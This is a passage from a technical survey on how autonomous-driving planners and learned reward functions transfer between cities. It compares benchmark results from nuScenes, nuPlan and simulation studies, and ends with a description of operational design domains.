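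Tests on nuScenes are usually open-loop, meaning software compares the planned path with the recording and the plan never affects where the vehicle goes. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the planner outputs six positions, one for each half-second of the next three seconds. Path error is the average distance between those positions and where the human driver went. The collision rate is how often the planned path would hit another road user if everyone else moved as they did in the recording.

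The planner SparseDrive-S has a path error of 0.65 metres on the standard split. When Yasarla and colleagues trained it in one city and tested it in the other, the error rose to 0.90 metres for Boston to Singapore and 1.01 metres for Singapore to Boston. The standard test does not show this increase, some of which comes from training on only about half as much data.

### Holding out Boston or Singapore

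Yasarla and colleagues tested two end-to-end planners, which turn camera images directly into a path. They also fine-tuned each planner on data from the test city. This table gives the path error and collision rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Planner | Test city | Trained only in the other city | Then fine-tuned in the test city |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive-S | Singapore | 0.904 m, 0.174% | 0.544 m, 0.114% |
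| SparseDrive-S | Boston | 1.014 m, 0.241% | 0.671 m, 0.122% |
| VAD-T | Singapore | 1.245 m, 0.430% | 1.193 m, 0.263% |
| VAD-T | Boston | 1.157 m, 0.224% | 1.105 m, 0.190% |

If we use the fine-tuned planner in place of a locally trained one, SparseDrive-S has a transfer gap of about 0.35 metres in both directions, while VAD-T's is only 0.05 metres. VAD-T's smaller gap does not mean it transfers better. Its path error is 0.91 metres on the standard split, where it trains on both cities together, so the fine-tuned versions in the table are poor local baselines and make the gap look small.

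RoCA is a training method that pulls a planner's output towards the paths people drove in similar scenes. With no data from the test city, it reduced the error of SparseDrive-S to 0.791 metres in Singapore and 0.886 metres in Boston, closing about a third of the gap in each direction. The recordings and the drivers in them were the same as before, so different preferences in the two cities can't explain that third of the gap.

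Qian and colleagues' CityTransfer benchmark trains on all the Singapore scenes and tests on the Boston ones. The UniAD planner had a path error of 1.045 metres and a collision rate of 0.442% when it trained only on Singapore, against 0.871 metres and 0.373% when it trained on both cities. The second version also had 2.3 times as many samples, so the improvement may not come only from including Boston data. The collision rates are also noisy. In another of their experiments, halving the real training data lowered the collision rate from 0.350% to 0.333%.

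Perception degraded much more than planning. Separate models for detecting objects and labelling the road layout lost 38% and 43% of their accuracy when trained on Singapore alone, while UniAD's path error rose by 20%.

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive only on Boston data and tested it in three districts of Singapore.

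| Test area | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

These figures compare one planner's scores in two cities, so they could partly reflect harder driving in Singapore. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because in RoCA's results SparseDrive-S did better in Singapore than in Boston once it had local data. The size of the increase in collisions, from 0.01% in Boston to as much as 0.51% in Singapore, is imprecise. nuScenes has only about 6,000 test samples across both cities, so the Boston figure can represent no more than a handful of collisions.

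The Singapore districts also differ a lot from one another. One-North and Queenstown have nearly the same path error, but One-North's collision rate is more than four times as high. Path error is evidently a poor guide to whether a planned path is safe.

### What path error leaves out

If a human driver travels at 10 metres per second and a planner follows the same line at 10.5, the two are 0.25 metres apart after half a second and 1.5 metres apart after three seconds. The average error is 0.875 metres, five times the gap between UniAD's two versions in Boston, though a passenger would hardly notice the difference in speed. A path half a metre too close to a cyclist would have a smaller error but could be much more dangerous.

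A planner can also get a low path error without using information about its surroundings. AD-MLP is a small network that plans from the vehicle's own recent motion and a command such as "turn left", without camera images. In the comparison that Yasarla and colleagues report, AD-MLP and PARA-Drive, a planner that uses cameras, both have an error of 0.66 metres. But in scenes where the vehicle has to turn, AD-MLP's collision rate is 1.40%, against 0.24% for PARA-Drive. Most driving continues in the same direction at a similar speed, so an average over all scenes is a poor measure of how a planner performs at the moments when an unfamiliar city matters.

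Open-loop tests also restart the planner from the human driver's position at every step. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the vehicle along the planned path and the planner continues from the resulting position, so small errors can build up.

Fine-tuning can improve a planner's open-loop results in a new city but worsen its closed-loop results. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, fine-tuned a planner on three nuPlan cities and tested it in the fourth, holding out each city in turn. In Singapore, fine-tuning improved their open-loop measure by 35%, from 8.64 to 5.60 metres. In closed-loop simulation, the planner's score fell from 0.858 to 0.598 out of 1, partly because it left the drivable area more often. Closed-loop scores fell in all four held-out cities, significantly in three.

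Their open-loop measure is cruder than path error. It records how far the plan strays sideways from the starting lane's direction within eight seconds, so a correct turn counts as a large error. A planner that barely moves would score well in any city. In a separate test on Japanese maps, one method achieved a low value while moving the vehicle only 12 metres in eight seconds.

Closed-loop test scores from different cities also need careful comparison. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, for example, warns that its measure of realistic driving depends on the city, so its scores can't be compared directly between cities.

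### Predicting traffic without cameras

Giving a system the true positions of other road users and an accurate map rules out perception errors. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) did this for AutoBot, a model that predicts where vehicles will go. They trained a separate version on 10,000 samples from each of three nuPlan cities and tested each version in all three.

The model predicts six possible paths for a vehicle over the next six seconds. Its error is the distance in metres between the vehicle's actual end point and the nearest predicted end point, plus a penalty of up to 1 if the model assigned that path a low probability.

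| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Each column compares local and imported models on the same streets, so the difference in their errors is a true transfer gap. Local models have an average error of 2.2, and imported models average 1.45 more. Because all the data come from one dataset with the same labelling and map format, this is good evidence that a large gap can remain without any perception errors.

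Feng and colleagues attribute the Singapore model's poor average to driving on the left. That probably contributes, but it can't explain all the results, because the Boston model loses more in Pittsburgh, where people also drive on the right, than in Singapore. The gap between the two American cities also differs by direction, at 1.7 for the Boston model in Pittsburgh and only 0.5 for the Pittsburgh model in Boston. As with Google's routing rewards, the result depends on which city the training data comes from.

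A city's recordings might transfer badly because they contain too few kinds of manoeuvre. Feng and colleagues trained models on 30,000 samples from each of three datasets, and the model trained on Waymo's data had the lowest average error. Waymo's recordings include about twice as many turns as the other two datasets. This finding concerns datasets rather than cities, but it suggests that an engineer with a fixed budget should look for varied driving before collecting more of the same.

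Training in one city can even help in others if it teaches the system a skill it lacked. *Dash2Sim* (2026) used dashcam videos to test path prediction in road works in 17 cities. Fine-tuning an existing model on Los Angeles alone improved its predictions in most of the cities, including ones it had never trained on. The comparison model had no special training for road works, so the result does not show that data from Los Angeles are as good as local data.

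### Closed-loop tests in five new cities

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners developed on nuPlan, without further training, in 1,182 scenarios from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. The study ran the scenarios, which come from drone recordings, in closed-loop simulation with accurate maps and object positions. In each scenario, the planner took the place of one human-driven vehicle for 15 seconds. The study excluded cases in which the original driver's path failed basic checks.

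The score runs from 0 to 100. It is a weighted average of measures such as progress, comfort and time to collision, but it drops to zero for serious safety violations such as causing a collision. The first three columns of scores come from simulations in which other traffic repeats its recorded movements. In the last column, the other cars react to the planner's vehicle.

| Planner | How it works | nuPlan | New cities | San Francisco only | New cities, reacting traffic |
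|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | — | 96.39 | 90.71 | 93.97 | 71.63 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 72.57 | 86.47 | 70.27 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | 92.84 | 48.07 | 77.77 | 49.95 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.87 | 37.49 | 36.80 | 49.39 |
| PLUTO | imitation plus rules | 92.88 | 36.74 | 59.53 | 63.03 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.27 | 34.00 | 40.28 | 49.44 |

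The three planners that use imitation kept only about 40% of their nuPlan scores in the five new cities. The simulator gave them the true positions of everyone nearby, and traffic in all five cities keeps to the right, so neither perception errors nor driving on the left can explain the drop.

The new scenarios are also harder in ways that have little to do with a change of city. They include parking lots and pedestrian areas, with many more cyclists and people on foot. A drone records road users that a parked van would hide from a car's sensors, so a planner can't drive through them as if they weren't there. PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, still lost almost half its score. It failed mostly by making too little progress, covering on average about half the distance the human driver did.

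The town of Sindelfingen has a large influence on the averages because it supplies 41% of the scenarios, and PLUTO scored only 11.94 there. Without it, PLUTO would average about 54 and PDM-Closed about 63. PLUTO's score also depends on how simulated traffic behaves, rising by 26 points when other cars can react to it. In nuPlan's own cities, the same change makes almost no difference to PLUTO's score.

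No planner in this experiment was trained on the new cities, so the results do not measure a transfer gap. A locally trained planner might also struggle in a crowded German street. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating the effects of street layout, crowding and local driving norms to future work. By contrast, the planner Vasudevan and colleagues tested lost little performance when they left a nuPlan city out of training, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the planner and on how different the new scenes are.

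### Failures with perfect object positions

A planner can fail in a new situation even when it has perfect information and the aim of driving is unchanged. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents 100 pairs of short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic but differ in one feature, such as the shape of an obstacle. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives true object positions, lost 25% of its combined score for safe driving and completed routes.

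PlanT 2.0 drove around a construction site perfectly when there were traffic cones beside it, but failed every time once the team removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. Any sensible reward would penalize hitting the sign in both cases, but the planner had learned to change lanes when it encountered cones. Habits like this could easily fail in a foreign city that uses different barriers, even if drivers there want the same things.

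The CARLA simulator has several artificial towns, so researchers can change the road layout while keeping the same vehicle and cameras. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses this design, with 12 training routes in two towns and 12 test routes in two others. This design removes many of the differences between real datasets, but also most of the differences between real drivers.

Small control errors can also cause failures, even in familiar cities. In the second part of their benchmark, Canevaro and colleagues added random disturbances to the vehicle's steering and acceleration. Under the strongest disturbances, which lasted long enough to push the vehicle off course, PlanTF's score in nuPlan's own cities fell from 84 to 43, while CaRL's fell from 94 to 87. Imitation gives a planner few examples of recovering from mistakes, because human drivers rarely drift out of their lane. If unfamiliar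 streets cause more small mistakes, an imitating planner may fail there for the same reason.

### What the results say about rewards

CaRL is the only planner in the *Shift & Drift* comparison that learned by maximizing a reward, and it transferred best, keeping 77% of its nuPlan score. Its hand-written reward favours progress, safety and comfort, which are desirable in any city. Canevaro and colleagues suggest this as one reason CaRL transferred well. They also mention that its training included recovering from its own mistakes and driving in two kinds of simulated traffic, but they do not isolate the effect of each factor. The reward also closely resembles the benchmark's score, which gives CaRL an advantage over planners that learned to copy people.

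CaRL used its reward only during training, so even its Munich result tests the policy it learned from nuPlan. Its score of 58 there could mean that the reward is wrong for Munich, or that the reward is fine and the policy had too little practice with crowds. To tell which, researchers would have to train a new policy in Munich with the same reward and see whether it drove well.

The most direct evidence about a reward comes from Canevaro and colleagues' check of the benchmark itself. The nuPlan score is in effect a hand-written reward function. With its original settings, human drivers scored 96 in nuPlan's cities but only about 65 in the new cities. Canevaro and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to safe manoeuvres that the rule counted as violations. After they loosened several limits, such as reducing the minimum time to collision from 1 second to 0.5, the human score in the new cities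 rose to about 91.

A planner that maximized the original score in these cities would avoid close passes that local drivers consider normal, and could wait a long time in a busy street. Its reward would include the right terms but set their thresholds wrongly. Adjusting a few numbers fixed most of the problem, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a reward.

Local driving norms may not explain all of the difference. The team also had to raise the distance a vehicle may stray outside the drivable area from 0.3 to 3 metres, roughly the width of a lane. Drivers do leave their lane to get around people in shared streets, but such a loose limit may also compensate for errors in the converted maps. If so, correcting the maps would be safer than loosening the reward, because a vehicle trained with the 3-metre limit would lose no points for driving 2 metres outside the drivable area.

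## Experiments on adapting to a new city

Researchers can retrain a policy in a new city with the reward unchanged to test whether the policy or the reward causes its failures there. Two projects from 2026 tried roughly this in simulation, both with rewards that engineers wrote by hand. Other methods change the reward, a planner's rules or its predictions of other drivers, and each needs different information about the city.

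### The same reward on a new map

Companies usually prepare for a new city by recording human drivers there and training on the recordings. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* introduces NOMAD, a method that relies on the city's map instead. In the main experiment, the team adapted a policy from Boston to Singapore:

1. They trained a policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 short recordings from Boston.
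2. They took the lane maps of 3,200 places in Singapore and generated eight traffic scenes on each. A simple program put vehicles in lanes, gave them speeds and chose goals further along the road.
3. They let copies of the policy drive all the vehicles in each scene, an arrangement known as self-play. At each time step, a vehicle gained 1.0 for reaching its goal, lost 0.75 for a collision and lost 0.75 for being off the road.
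4. They used reinforcement learning to increase this reward, with a penalty for straying from the Boston policy.

Training took a billion driving steps, or 72 hours on one data-centre GPU. The team tested the policy on 800 recorded Singapore scenes held out of training. Success is the share of vehicles that come within 2 metres of their goal in nine seconds. Realism runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the simulated speeds, accelerations, gaps and road positions match those of human drivers in the same scenes.

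| Policy tested in Singapore | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42.25% | 0.6795 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55.49% | 0.7011 |
| NOMAD | 87.28–94.27% | 0.7570–0.7697 |
| Recorded human driving, in the policy's action format | 88.26% | 0.8056 |

NOMAD's results are a range because the team saved many versions during training, and those with the highest success rates were slightly less realistic. A typical version succeeds over 90% of the time, with a realism score of about 0.765. The human recordings have a success rate below 100% only because the simulator rounds each movement to one of a fixed set of actions.

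Most of the improvement came from vehicles staying on the road. Failures fell from 57.7% to 7.7%, and failures in which the vehicle left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, which accounts for 70% of the difference. For example, some of the Boston policy's vehicles drifted off Singapore's narrower streets. However, success is a generous measure because it is also the first term of the reward and, as defined, does not require avoiding collisions.

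### Separating the policy from the reward

To test how much the Singapore map mattered, the team trained the Boston policy by self-play on scenes from Boston, using the same reward. In Singapore, the resulting policy did better than plain imitation but far worse than NOMAD. Both policies had the same reward and the same amount of self-play, so the difference must come mainly from the city where they trained. The comparison is imperfect because the Boston scenes came from recordings and the Singapore scenes from the generator. Even so, it is the clearest evidence in these driving experiments that a policy can fail in a new city while its reward is still good enough to train a better one.

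To measure the transfer gap, the team also trained a local policy, first by imitation of Singapore drivers and then by self-play with the same reward on both recorded and generated scenes. By these two measures, it was only modestly better than NOMAD, so local recordings added little beyond self-play on local streets.

Driving on the left explains little of the Boston policy's poor performance in Singapore. When the team mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept to the right, the success rate rose only from 42.25% to 43.96%. NOMAD's gains from Boston to Pittsburgh, where people also drive on the right, were comparable to its gains from Boston to Singapore.

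One weakness of self-play is that vehicles sharing a policy may learn to make room for one another in ways that human drivers don't. The team checked this by letting the policy control one vehicle while the others replayed their recorded movements. NOMAD succeeded less often in this test but still did far better than the Boston policy.

### What three terms leave out

The reward doesn't account for smooth braking, comfortable gaps or normal speeds, so a vehicle that drives jerkily to its goal earns the same 1.0 as one that drives there smoothly in the same time. When the team trained a policy from scratch in Singapore with this reward and no imitation, it reached its goals 99% of the time, but its realism levelled off between 0.65 and 0.70.

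NOMAD makes up for the missing terms with its penalty for departing from the Boston policy:

penalty = 0.08 × average over time steps of [sum over actions of p₀ × ln(p₀ / p)]

Here p₀ is the probability that the Boston policy gives an action and p is the probability under the new policy. Suppose there are only two actions, drifting right and keeping left, and the Boston policy drifts right 90% of the time. A new policy that does so 10% of the time has a penalty of 0.14 if the situation recurs at every step. Reducing the 10% to 0.1% raises the penalty to 0.47. Reaching a goal is worth 1.0, so the new policy can afford to change sides, but it has a strong reason to keep any Boston habit that does not interfere with reaching goals. (The comparison is rough because the algorithm rescales rewards during training.)

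The weight of 0.08 is a compromise, because larger weights made driving more realistic but reduced success, and smaller ones did the reverse. Even at 0.08, NOMAD lost some of the smoothness it had copied from people as it learned Singapore's streets. During training, the part of the realism score that covers speed and acceleration fell from about 0.51 to 0.42, while the part that covers position on the road rose from about 0.55 to over 0.87.

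The penalty also carries Boston driving habits over to Singapore. If Singapore drivers leave larger gaps or give way more readily, neither the map nor the reward contains that information. Self-play can't supply it either, because it only teaches the policy to coordinate with copies of itself, which started with the same Boston habits.

NOMAD needs a lane map, speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density. In the experiment, the team estimated density from Singapore recordings and replaced the missing speed limits with the highest speed in each recorded scene. Both could come from other sources. Moderate errors in density made almost no difference, but large ones reduced success.

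The generated scenes had about as many vehicles per kilometre of lane as the test recordings, but the vehicles were farther apart. The typical distance to the nearest vehicle was 124 metres, compared with 27 metres in the recordings. The maps also did not show kerbside parking, so the generator could not place parked cars realistically, and some adapted vehicles became too cautious to pass a row of parked cars in time.

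### A policy that did not need the new map

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies entirely by self-play, without imitation. The policies can drive in a new city without training on that city's map. The reward for vehicles has a dozen terms, including penalties for hard braking, running red lights and pointing away from the lane's direction.

During training, most of the reward weights vary from vehicle to vehicle, and a single policy receives each vehicle's weights as an input, so it learns to drive under many versions of the reward. The simulator also varies how quickly vehicles can accelerate and turn, and adds obstacles such as roadworks, crashed cars and pedestrians who step into the road.

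To study transfer, Wu and colleagues trained separate policies on maps from different places and tested each one elsewhere without further training. A policy trained on American cities, where traffic drives on the right, scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore. The comparison policy, trained on maps from all four nuPlan cities including Singapore, scored 0.748. A third policy, trained on maps from Waymo's right-hand-traffic dataset, scored 0.753.

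Each score averages only about 100 scenes, so the differences between them are not meaningful. The comparison policy is also a weak local baseline because only part of its training data came from Singapore, and the study includes no policy trained on Singapore alone. Still, a policy that drove on the wrong side of the road would surely have scored much lower, and the Singapore result was also among the best on a separate safety test.

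TerraZero's realism score of 0.747 is not comparable with NOMAD's 0.765 because the two projects weight the parts of the score differently. TerraZero's vehicles also head for random goals, while NOMAD's test uses the places where the recorded drivers went.

Scores varied more between test cities than between training maps. A policy trained on only five artificial towns came within 0.011 of the best average realism score. Every policy scored lowest on realism in Boston, largely because errors in the converted map made even human drivers appear to leave the road. Comparing one policy's scores in Boston and Singapore would therefore have made these map errors look like a transfer problem.

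### Which side of the road

NOMAD's starting policy and TerraZero's American policy were both trained only on right-hand traffic. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, NOMAD's policy tended to drift right, while TerraZero's kept left. In recordings from Boston, the right-hand side of a two-way road is also the side where the lane runs in the driver's direction. A policy can copy those drivers perfectly by following either the side of the road or the lane direction, and imitation does not favor lane direction, the cue that still works in Singapore. The same ambiguity arises when two features of a route always vary together.

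TerraZero's reward depends on lane direction. At the highest weight used in training, a vehicle facing straight against its lane loses about 0.08 per step. That is 0.8 a second, nearly as much as the vehicle earns for reaching a goal. The policy's inputs include the direction of each nearby lane relative to the vehicle, so it has the information to avoid the penalty on any map.

Exploration probably also helps a policy adapt to a new city. A policy trained from scratch drives almost at random at first, so it loses reward thousands of times for ending up at odd angles and in the wrong lanes. Recordings of human driving contain very few such situations. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the variation in vehicle handling and reward weights, but they did not test whether the American policy would fail in Singapore without the lane-direction penalty.

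NOMAD's reward has no term for lane direction. Its policy learned to keep left because vehicles in the generated Singapore scenes start in correctly directed lanes and have goals further along them. Vehicles that keep left therefore reach their goals without meeting another vehicle head-on. Learning this depends on training with the Singapore map. TerraZero's policy learned a more general habit, but this required engineers to write a longer reward.

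### From hand-written rewards to learned ones

Both projects show that one reward function can be useful in two very different cities. They give much weaker evidence about rewards learned from people, because engineers chose the terms in these reward functions, and terms such as collisions and lane direction mean the same thing everywhere.

A reward inferred from Boston recordings could easily have the same problem as the imitation policy, because a reward for keeping right would fit those recordings about as well as a reward for following the lane. If the algorithm inferred a reward for keeping right, retraining in Singapore would make the policy better at driving on the wrong side of the road. Any method that adapts the policy but keeps the reward fixed carries this risk.

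Neither project directly tested whether a reward transfers between cities, though such a test would be fairly simple to run with the same simulators. Researchers could learn one reward from Boston drivers and another from Singapore drivers, train a new policy with each on the Singapore map, and compare how well the policies drive. The policies would be trained the same way apart from the reward, so the difference in performance would measure how much is lost by using the Boston reward in Singapore.

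TerraZero's planner takes 19 reward parameters as inputs, and Wu and colleagues adjusted its inputs for two benchmarks without retraining it. To match local preferences, a company could in principle estimate some of these parameters from local drivers and enter them directly, provided the values fell within the ranges used in training.

### Updating a learned reward with a few local trips

A company entering a new city may have only a few hundred local trips, too few to learn a reward function from scratch. Hierarchical Bayesian methods combine those trips with data from other cities. They treat each city's reward weights as a draw from a distribution shared across cities, so data from earlier cities show which weights are typical and how much they vary.

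The idea comes from work on learning the goals of several people at once. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, used prior distributions to express how closely related different experts or tasks are. Arora and Doshi describe an extension that adds a hyperprior, a probability distribution over the possible priors. The method can then learn from the data how much experts vary, instead of having that number fixed in advance. Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a framework of this type that includes most earlier IRL algorithms as special cases and allows for imperfect experts. They tested it on an artificial problem and on GPS traces from taxis.

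To illustrate the method with a single weight, suppose it measures how many extra seconds people will drive to avoid a turn across oncoming traffic. Estimates from earlier cities average 30 seconds, with a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate has a standard error of 6, so part of that variation is noise, and the true standard deviation between cities is √(10² − 6²) = 8.

In the new city, 50 trips give an estimate of 50 seconds with a standard error of 16. If the distributions are normal, the best combination weights each number by one over its variance:

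combined value = (30/8² + 50/16²) / (1/8² + 1/16²) = 34 seconds

The earlier cities get four times the weight of the local trips because their variance is a quarter as large. This weighting is called shrinkage because it moves a noisy estimate towards the typical value. The table shows how the result would change if more trips gave the same local estimate.

| Local trips | Standard error of local estimate | Combined value | Standard deviation of combined value |
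|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 30 s | 8.0 s |
| 50 | 16 s | 34 s | 7.2 s |
| 200 | 8 s | 40 s | 5.7 s |
| 800 | 4 s | 46 s | 3.6 s |

The first 50 trips reduce the uncertainty only from 8 seconds to 7.2. With 800 trips, the local estimate alone has an error of 4 seconds, so the other cities add little. Combining the local and imported values is most useful between these two points. At 200 trips, each value alone would be off by about 8 seconds, while the combined value is off by about 5.7.

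Shrinkage works well on average but badly for an unusual city. If drivers in the new city would go 50 seconds out of their way, the combined value after 50 trips is 16 seconds too low. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, by Choi and Kim, partly addresses this problem by sorting behaviour into groups with different rewards, without fixing the number of groups beforehand.

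If earlier cities had formed one group near 25 seconds and another near 50, a local estimate of 50 would suggest that the new city belongs to the second group, and the combined value would stay close to 50. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, the method can use what it has learned to estimate the reward behind a new trajectory efficiently. The groups could also represent kinds of driver within each city, which may fit the evidence better because people in the same city differ widely.

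Data from earlier cities can also help estimate trade-offs that local trips don't determine. In the earlier example of a regular grid with 10 junctions per kilometre, the planner can infer from trips a total penalty of 10 per kilometre, but not how much of it is due to junctions. If drivers elsewhere typically assign a penalty of 0.8 to a junction, the most likely split is 8 for the junctions and 2 for the distance. The planner can then choose sensible routes in irregular suburbs where it has no trip data.

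This method uses several cities without assuming that all the experts share one reward, as the theorems of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do. It still needs comparable weights, such as seconds per turn, because raw coefficients also depend on how consistently drivers choose.

### Meta-learning and fine-tuning

Engineers can get a similar effect without writing down a prior. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) use demonstrations of other tasks to train a model to infer a new task's reward from only a few examples. For routing, each earlier city would be a practice task. The algorithm would adapt a shared starting reward to a few of that city's trips, test the adapted reward on other trips there, and use the result to improve the starting reward. Xu and colleagues showed that this approach can reduce the number of demonstrations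 needed, but they recovered rewards from images rather than road maps, so their results don't show how many trips a new city would require.

Ordinary fine-tuning starts from a reward learned elsewhere and keeps fitting it to local trips. The result depends heavily on how long the fitting runs. In the turning example, suppose each round closes a tenth of the gap between the current weight and the local estimate. Starting from 30, the weight is 33.8 after two rounds, almost exactly the shrinkage result for 50 trips, and 48 after 22 rounds. The influence of the earlier cities therefore shrinks with each round and is lost if fitting runs to the end. An engineer with only 50 noisy trips should stop early, but needs data from other cities or local trips held out from fitting to decide when.

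Fine-tuning results for planners do not establish how well this would work for rewards. SparseDrive-S, for example, improved greatly with data from its test city, but it fine-tuned a policy that copies human paths, not a reward function. Google's separate regional rewards would be good for testing this, because researchers could build the prior from all but one region and measure how accuracy in the remaining region grows with the number of trips used from it.

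All three approaches need informative local trips. Choosing where to collect them, as Villin and colleagues do with training environments, could reduce the number needed. If no local trip involves a choice about a toll road, fine-tuning leaves the toll weight unchanged, and a hierarchical method can change it only through its links with other weights. A few trips also can't reveal a feature that the reward lacks, such as street lighting, or correct an error that all the earlier cities share.

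### Written traffic rules

Some differences in local driving rules are written down. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, a system that adapts a driving plan to the local driver's handbook. Its inputs, all in ordinary language, are the handbook, the original plan, a description of the scene and a note of anything unexpected, such as another driver honking. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, which the system uses to find relevant paragraphs in the handbook. GPT-4 then rewrites the plan using those paragraphs.

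If a driver from San Francisco plans to turn right at a red light in New York, LLaDA changes the plan so that the driver waits, unless a sign permits the turn. LLaDA doesn't need recordings of New York drivers, and the same system can adapt to another country using that country's driving handbook.

LLaDA can also miss important details. In one example, an emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a German motorway, and LLaDA's instruction is to move right. German drivers are supposed to open a corridor, with those in the leftmost lane moving left, so the instruction would be wrong for drivers in that lane. When 24 people rated LLaDA's instructions in eight situations, they judged the instruction to strictly follow local law in 70.3% of ratings and to be very or extremely helpful in 82.8%. In at least one rating in eight, they therefore found an instruction helpful but not strictly lawful.

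The driving results are weak. Li and colleagues trained a planner on recordings from Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston, with and without LLaDA's advice. With the advice, the average path error fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. The dataset, nuScenes, is so small that the drop in collisions amounts to about one test sample. They did not compare the results with those of a planner trained in Boston, so the experiment does not show how much of the transfer gap the advice closed. The averages may also hide a useful effect at the few junctions where the two cities' rules differ.

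A handbook is more useful for ruling out actions than for setting reward weights. A planner with a reward learned in San Francisco can use the New York handbook to determine when not to turn right, but not how much to lower the value of a route with several right turns. The system also can't learn from a handbook how closely drivers follow one another or how often they yield when they should. The system's advice depends on an accurate description of the scene, and in 2024 Li and colleagues considered the language model too slow for continuous use while driving.

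### Predicting local drivers

AdaptiveDriver, the planner that Vasudevan and colleagues built from their car-following models, uses the same scoring rule in every city, in effect a hand-written reward, but adapts its predictions of other drivers. It observes nearby vehicles for two seconds and estimates how they drive, for example how large a gap they keep. It then simulates how they would react to each of many possible paths for its own vehicle, and follows the path that scores highest for progress, comfort and obeying traffic rules.

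Vasudevan and colleagues tested the prediction model in unfamiliar places by training it on three nuPlan cities and driving in the fourth. The table compares this version with one trained on all four cities and with PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that the method extends. PDM-Closed assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed. Scores are out of 100, in simulations where other traffic reacts to the car.

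| Test city | PDM-Closed | AdaptiveDriver, city held out | AdaptiveDriver, all four cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 95.21 | 97.21 | 97.25 |
| Singapore | 94.15 | 95.12 | 95.20 |
| Pittsburgh | 90.59 | 92.02 | 92.42 |
| Boston | 94.45 | 96.23 | 96.44 |

Leaving out the test city lowered the planner's score by between 0.04 and 0.40 points, and the planner kept more than three quarters of its advantage over PDM-Closed in every city. Each city has only about 140 test scenes, so the smallest losses could be due to chance.

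The reactive simulation is easier for AdaptiveDriver than real traffic would be, because the other cars follow the same car-following formula that the planner uses for its predictions, with fixed settings that do not reflect each city's driving habits. When the other vehicles instead repeated their recorded movements, leaving Pittsburgh out of training lowered AdaptiveDriver's score there by 0.79 points, to 91.60, below PDM-Closed's 92.94. AdaptiveDriver still beat PDM-Closed in the other three cities in this simulation.

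*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* criticizes AdaptiveDriver for needing recordings from each new city to calibrate its predictions. This criticism applies to the version with one set of parameters per city. The version in the table groups drivers by style across cities, so in a new city it needs a map and two seconds of observation. It also needs varied recordings from elsewhere. Its car-following formula covers only speed and distance within a lane, so it can't anticipate another driver's lane change or merge.

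Better predictions of how other road users move do not correct wrong standards for the vehicle's own driving, such as how close it may pass to a cyclist or how long it should wait behind a double-parked van. If people in the new city have different standards for these things, AdaptiveDriver will predict their movements well but still drive by the old standards.

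## How operational design domains define where a vehicle may drive

Before a company can use any of these methods on public roads, it has to state where and under what conditions its vehicle may drive itself. Engineers and regulators call this description the operational design domain (ODD). Even if a new city meets every condition in a vehicle's ODD, the driving system may not work there, especially if it uses a reward function learned elsewhere, because an ODD describes the roads but includes very little about how people choose routes or treat one another on them.

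### What an ODD contains

An operational design domain (ODD) is usually defined as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". This definition comes from SAE International's J3016, a standard on levels of driving automation, and is quoted in BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). The conditions can concern weather, geography, time of day, or the presence or absence of certain kinds of road and traffic. Standardland's *ODD* gives the examples of a system that drives only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, and one that drives only inside a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

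An operational design domain (ODD) for a motorway system applies wherever there is a suitable motorway, much as a feature-based reward works on any map that records its features. An ODD that depends on a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, does not carry over to another city, and neither does a reward assigned to individual road segments. An ODD can combine both kinds of condition, so a company moving to a new city may have to redraw only the boundary.

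*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification known as PAS 1883, set out what an ODD description should list. It informed an international standard, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023). BSI withdrew the 2020 specification in March 2025, and BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard.

Both documents sort the entries into three classes:

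- Scenery is everything with a fixed location. It includes zones, types of road with their speed limits, lanes, slopes, junctions, bridges and tunnels.
- Environmental conditions include wind, rain, snow, fog, light and the vehicle's data connections.
- Dynamic elements are the things that move. They include the density and flow of traffic, the types of road user and the vehicle's own speed.

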